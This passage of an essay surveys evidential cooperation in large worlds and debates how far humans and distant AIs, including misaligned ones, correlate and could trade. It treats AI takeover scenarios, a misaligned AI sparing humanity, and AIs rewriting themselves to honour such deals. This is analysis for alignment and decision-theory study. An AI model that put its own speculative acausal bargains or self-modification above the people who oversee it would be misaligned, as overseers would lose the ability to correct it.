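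These figures leave out misaligned AIs. A group over which we have little influence can still be important if it is large enough. In *Implications of ECL*, Finnveden imagines that ten times as many actors share a certain conception of suffering as share your idea of a good future. Even if you correlate with them half as much on average, ECL makes reducing suffering five times as important as it would otherwise be. But he doesn't expect misaligned AIs to be numerous enough for this to matter much, so he thinks including them would at most double the multiplier. If they were as numerous as evolved civilizations, but we had a tenth as much influence over them on average, the multiplier would rise from about 2.5 to at most 2.8.

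The multiplier applies to work that makes AI behave better toward distant civilizations even if it turns out misaligned. For example, developers could try to avoid giving AIs spiteful values or an unwillingness to compromise, or try to prevent them from making bad decisions early on. According to *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs*, the main practical implication of ECL is that if we build AGI, it may be important to make it cooperative toward other value systems, whether or not it is aligned.

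### What to do about misaligned AI

Finnveden thinks ECL hardly weakens the case for preventing misalignment, even if it makes an AI takeover on Earth slightly less bad. Suppose we gave a misaligned AI's values half the weight of our own, his upper limit, but only if the AI had universe-wide values and was sympathetic to ECL. If a quarter of possible takeovers involved such AIs, preventing a takeover would be worth, on average, 87.5% of what it was worth before.

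ECL also weakens the case for preventing human extinction from causes other than AI, which is the main alternative for people focused on the long-term future. If humans died out, aliens might settle some of the space we would have used, and ECL gives us more reason to value what they do with it. Finnveden estimates that aliens would never reach only about a third of the space that humans could reach before them. He also guesses that there is a one-third chance that intelligence would not evolve again on Earth. Together, these figures suggest that only about 10% of the space would go unused. He still considers the effect minor, because ECL doesn't imply that we should value aliens' goals as highly as our own. But the effect partly offsets any shift in priorities away from alignment.

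A misaligned AI sympathetic to ECL might also treat humans better. It could leave us a utopia the size of the solar system instead of killing us, if it thought that distant agents wanted this and that helping them was evidence that they would help it. This only works if some distant agents value the survival of civilizations like ours more than the other things an AI could do with the same resources.

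Trying to benefit distant misaligned AIs directly is more speculative. In *ECL with AI*, Finnveden considers influencing what our AI would be like if it turned out misaligned. We could try to bring its values closer to those of distant AIs that are sympathetic to ECL, or make it more competent by their standards. He finds it very difficult to tell which changes would do more good than harm. We don't know what those AIs value, and making a misaligned AI more competent could make it more dangerous to us.

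## Objections to correlation across different values

Using these formulas requires an estimate of how much weaker a human's influence is over AIs than over agents with human values. One objection to ECL is that it is far too weak to matter in practice. Others are that we can't find out whom to help, that there is no fact about how strongly two agents correlate, and that a powerful AI would know too much to have any influence left.

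### Correlation that follows values

DiGiovanni argues that someone can accept the reasoning behind ECL and still have no reason to act differently. He sketches a model of decision-making in which agents should plausibly expect to correlate much more with those who share their values than with those who don't. He directs the objection at humans and early AIs, though he thinks it probably holds for advanced superintelligences too. In a later note, he wrote that the argument "basically holds up", but that he considers other topics more important.

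This would greatly weaken the case for a deal. If humans and AIs each have a hundredth as much influence over the other group as over their own, the condition for a deal in a large world is that their combined leverage exceeds 10,000. In the version of Treutlein's model with square-root returns, each side should then spend about 0.01% of its resources on the other's values, and it gains as much as it would from having 0.01% more resources. For a person with an 80,000-hour career, that gain is about eight extra hours, which they could easily use up working out what to do.

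The objection therefore reduces the gains but doesn't refute the argument that everyone can follow. People can correlate much more with one group and still correlate a little with another, and in this model the gains are zero only if the correlation is zero. But DiGiovanni only needs the gains to be too small to guide anyone's actions, and a gain of eight hours is that small.

Oesterheld's estimate is far higher. According to an FAQ on the EA Forum, he thinks acting on ECL is as good for his values as multiplying his resources, and those of correlated agents who share his values, by 1.5 to 5. In the square-root model with two equal sides, a deal is worth as much as doubling one's resources if influence doesn't depend on values, but only as much as a 1% increase if there is a tenfold gap. So his estimate requires either a small gap, or many more trading partners or better opportunities for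 trade than the model includes.

The best reply to the objection, also in the EA Forum FAQ, is that agents with very different options could all make the same abstract commitment to do their best from then on for the combined values of the agents they do ECL with. The FAQ expresses optimism that this commitment would occur naturally to many agents, that they could really make it, and that their situations would be similar enough when they decide whether to do so. If that is right, the choice to commit may depend little on what each agent values.

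A commenter on the FAQ doubts that humans can commit in this way, because intending to help other values doesn't make one's future self do it. If the future self does help when a concrete opportunity comes up, that may be evidence only about agents who face similar opportunities, not about agents who are deciding whether to commit. People could try cruder ways to commit, such as spending time in communities with different values, but the more specific the method, the less it resembles anything a distant agent is considering.

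The commenter is also wary of changing values irreversibly on the basis of such a complicated argument. An idealized agent could adopt new values on the condition that it returns to the old ones if the argument turns out to be confused. An AI that can rewrite itself might manage something like this, but a human can only make a resolution and hope to keep it. The abstract commitment was supposed to give humans and AIs the same decision, and this difference would make their decisions different again.

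Another reply is that small chances of influence add up. The EA Forum FAQ uses an example from Oesterheld: a box contains a million balls, and each draw has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of producing a blue one. The box almost certainly contains quite a few blue balls. Similarly, someone with a small, independent chance of influencing each of a huge number of agents can be confident of influencing many of them.

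This works less well for AIs, because the main doubts about them concern general differences between their minds and situations and ours. If a human's choice is no evidence about one misaligned AI's choice, it is probably no evidence about most other misaligned AIs' choices, so the chances of correlation aren't independent. Influence over agents who share our values also adds up, so a larger universe doesn't narrow the gap between that influence and our influence over AIs.

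### The wager for higher correlations

Finnveden guesses that we correlate three times less with civilizations that don't share our values, and he refers readers to a blog post by Treutlein that includes a wager in favor of higher correlations. It resembles the evidentialist's wager, an argument by MacAskill and colleagues that even people who doubt EDT should often follow it, because their choices matter far more if EDT is correct. Similarly, your choices matter more if they correlate with those of many agents than if they correlate only with those of your exact copies. You might therefore act as if the correlations are high, even if you think they probably aren't.

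A reader's comment under Finnveden's post points out that the wager is not an argument for correlation with agents who have different values. The agents who aren't exact copies of you could still largely share your values. In that case, following the wager just means pursuing those values, as you would have anyway.

The comment is right about this form of the wager. Suppose I am certain of my influence over agents who share my values, and there is a 10% chance that I have just as much over an equal number who don't, and otherwise none. If I help the other side, my influence on agents like me sets our values back in either case, but our values benefit only in the one case in ten where I also influence the other side. A 10% chance of full correlation is therefore worth no more than a certain correlation a tenth as strong.

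But the wager has some force if correlation across values goes together with higher correlation in general. Suppose there is a 10% chance that agents decide about ECL based on its logic, in which case I have an influence of 0.2 over everyone who considers it. Otherwise they decide by temperament, and I have an influence of 0.02 over agents with my values and none over the rest. My average influence is then 0.02 over agents with other values and 0.038 over agents with mine. The first is more than half the second, even though I think it 90% likely that I have no influence across values. These numbers are invented, and an AI would have to reason similarly before a deal was possible. Still, the example shows that thinking correlation with AIs is unlikely isn't enough reason to dismiss the case for it.

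### Knowing whom to help

Buhler (2025), in *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*, accepts that any human should in theory engage in ECL, but argues that this shouldn't change which causes they work on. He wrote the essay in 2023 and now thinks DiGiovanni's post makes the same case better. Buhler's essay explains why correlation might depend on values.

Buhler gives the example of Alice, who wants to devote her career to reducing the risk of suffering on an enormous scale. ECL should change her plans only if her decisions correlate with those of enough agents with different values, she can find out what those values are and how common they are, and she can then identify something better to do than what she was already doing. Buhler focuses on the second condition, finding out the values. He thinks Alice should start by assuming that she can't, and carry on as before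 unless she finds a good argument otherwise.

Oesterheld's approach assumes that the agents who correlate with Alice are a roughly representative sample of everyone willing to cooperate in this way. Buhler disagrees, arguing that when two agents make correlated decisions, the most likely reason is a shared origin, meaning similar genes, experiences or architectures. These also shape what the agents value, so the agents who correlate with Alice will tend to share her values. He compares this to animals that look and behave exactly alike, which sometimes evolve their similarities separately but much more often inherit them from a common ancestor.

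Buhler thinks that agents with the same decision theory correlate only if they also process evidence in similar ways and have seen compatible evidence. Alice might respond to the same idea differently depending on her mood or on who tells her about it, so even Alice on two different days may not correlate. He then asks whether Alice after lunch is more likely to correlate with Alice before lunch or with a random distant cooperator who shares no origin with her. He expects readers to choose the earlier Alice, and so to agree that shared origin matters most.

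Some of the agents who correlate with Alice may have different values, but they would have come to decide the way she does through some narrow set of circumstances, so there is no reason to expect them to be typical. To learn what they want, she would need extremely accurate simulations, which could use more resources than she would gain from the deal. If she guesses, Buhler thinks she is much more likely to be a "sucker" than to gain from trade.

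The fragility of correlation supports this argument less than the role of shared origin does. Moods and chance encounters also weaken Alice's correlation with people who share her values, and a deal in a large world depends on the ratio between her influence on those people and her influence on people with other values. The lunch example compares one earlier self with one stranger, whereas ECL is about whole populations. Distant agents have no ancestors in common with Alice. They share her origin only if a similar history happened where they live, and close repeats of human history should be far rarer than intelligent species in general. Weak evidence about the larger group might therefore still add up to more than strong evidence about the smaller one.

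This defense is harder to make for AIs. A distant AI lacks our genes and experiences and probably has a different architecture. If shared origin explains most correlation, AIs are therefore among the agents we should expect to influence least. Their values are also harder to guess than those of evolved aliens, since a misaligned AI could have almost any goal.

According to the EA Forum FAQ, even a narrow set of partners might have values roughly representative of a larger group that is easier to study, such as all evolved civilizations and their digital descendants. Buhler rejects this assumption, but the FAQ's practical advice depends on it less. The FAQ recommends leaving the details to the future and, for now, favoring actions that are good according to a wide range of value systems, such as making AI cooperative. A powerful AI might be able to run the simulations that Alice can't. The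 effort to make AI cooperative has to be genuine, because a superficial effort would be evidence that other civilizations also make only superficial efforts. It could also take resources away from alignment.

### Whether an estimate of correlation can be wrong

These arguments treat the correlation between humans and AIs as something we could in principle get right, but any estimate of it includes a prediction that can never be tested. Suppose a human thinks there is a 90% chance that a distant AI will spend something on human happiness if the human spends something on paperclips, and a 30% chance if not. The human's influence is the difference, 60 percentage points. The human will either spend something on paperclips or not, and the prediction for the option not taken can never be tested, even if someone could travel to the AI and look.

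Capable agents should come to agree about mathematics and physics, because they can check their predictions against facts. They get much less correction on the rules of thumb they use to imagine the results of choices they don't make. Two agents could therefore agree on every fact and still disagree about how strongly they correlate, with neither making a mistake. For example, a human might decline to commit to a deal because they expect AIs to respond badly, when the AIs would have seen the commitment as a reason to reciprocate, and neither side would ever discover what it had missed.

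This problem is probably worse between humans and AIs than among humans. Humans have similar rules of thumb because they have similar brains and a shared language, while AIs with a different history might have very different rules of thumb. But if only a few methods are really good at predicting complicated reasoning, all sufficiently capable agents might discover them and reach similar estimates.

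People who disagree about a correlation could test the methods behind their estimates on many questions with answers they can check, then use the more successful method on the question they can't check. They could instead pool their methods from the start and compare how well each does on all the evidence either person has seen, which would be more thorough but take more work. Logical induction provides a formal model of this pooling. It represents a reasoner as a market in which traders bet on mathematical statements, and successful traders gain more influence over the reasoner's beliefs. Two such reasoners could combine their traders in one market.

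The proposal assumes that methods which predict facts well will also be good at judging choices that are never made. A method may also include so much information that the human can tell from it what the AI does, and then the human has no influence left to estimate. Two human researchers could pool their methods, but a human and a distant AI could at best arrive at similar methods independently.

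Disagreement doesn't always prevent a deal, because each party judges the deal by its own estimate of its influence. It can even make unusual deals possible. In an example from Finnveden, Alice and Bob can each pay $1 to send the other $3, and can cheaply check a claim that bears on their correlation. Suppose their influence over each other is 0.5 if the claim is true and 0.1 if it is false. Alice thinks the claim is 10% likely to be true, and Bob thinks 50%. Ignoring the cost of checking, if both pay only when the claim is true, Alice expects to gain $0.05 and Bob $0.25. If Bob instead pays only when it is false, Alice's expected gain rises to $0.17 and Bob's stays at $0.25.

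This second arrangement is partly a bet on their disagreement, and Finnveden notes that agents who like to bet and have wrong beliefs will lose. It also requires Alice and Bob to know that they disagree. Humans and distant AIs can only guess at each other's estimates, so they would have trouble agreeing on terms even for an ordinary deal.

### What an agent already knows

An AI that already knows what we did has no influence left over us, but the EA Forum FAQ suggests that updatelessness might help. An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best before it learned what it now knows, so it can still honor a deal it would otherwise have reason to abandon.

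It isn't clear that an agent following EDT would choose to become updateless. In the earlier example where Alice picks a program to play for her, she rejects the cooperative program, which is a simple updateless version of EDT. Finnveden uses "son-of-EDT" to mean whatever an EDT agent would turn itself into. He argues that son-of-EDT would help the agents that the original agent correlated with, and would keep looking for evidence about who those agents were.

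The most useful evidence concerns who can influence you. In one of Finnveden's games, Alice, Bob and Carol can each pay $1 to send $3 to either of the others. Alice believes she has an influence of 0.5 over Bob, Bob believes the same about Carol, and Carol about Alice. They believe they have none in the other direction. As in the earlier circle, Alice should send the money to Carol, and she expects to gain 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50.

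Each player can now also pay $0.10 to learn whether any one of these influences is total or zero. The two results are equally likely, and each influence is independent of the others. If Alice checks her influence over Bob and pays Carol only if it is total, she pays half as often. But Bob follows the same policy and pays Alice only if he influences Carol, so her expected gain falls to $0.15. If Alice instead checks whether Carol influences her, and pays Carol only if she does, Alice also pays half as often. Bob then checks whether Alice influences him, so he pays in exactly the cases where her choice makes a difference, and her expected gain rises to $0.90.

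By this reasoning, an AI that changed itself early could go on to study civilizations like ours without losing its reason to help them. It would assess whether those civilizations, given what they knew, had influence over the AI as it was when it made the change. It would have to leave its own decision out of the calculation, because once you take Alice's choice as given, its probability is 1 whatever Carol does, and Carol seems to have no influence. Finnveden thinks the AI could safely use any other information that doesn't result from its own action, and he proves that, on his assumptions, such information leaves the expected influence unchanged.

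An AI that learned about us first and changed itself later would have less reason to help, because its influence over us might already be gone. The EA Forum FAQ similarly says that people may need to commit to ECL early if their influence over others declines with time.

A deal can also fail because one party learns that it has the stronger position. Finnveden imagines that Alice and Bob each have a 50% chance of gaining power, and agree that if only one of them does, the winner will help the other. Both may want this deal beforehand, but once Alice learns that she has won, she may have no reason to keep it. Civilizations that haven't yet built AGI face a similar situation, because they don't know whether their AIs will share their values. They could agree that those whose AIs do will help the values of those whose AIs don't, but they might have to commit before they know the outcome.

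These results depend on Finnveden setting prediction aside. He assumes that nothing Alice does can affect what Bob believes about her, except through her influence on a single choice of Bob's. A superintelligence that can reconstruct how earlier civilizations behaved would violate this assumption, and Finnveden suspects that his conclusions would then need many more caveats. For example, if Alice and Bob could see each other's programs, the cooperative program would do much better than the one that always refuses.
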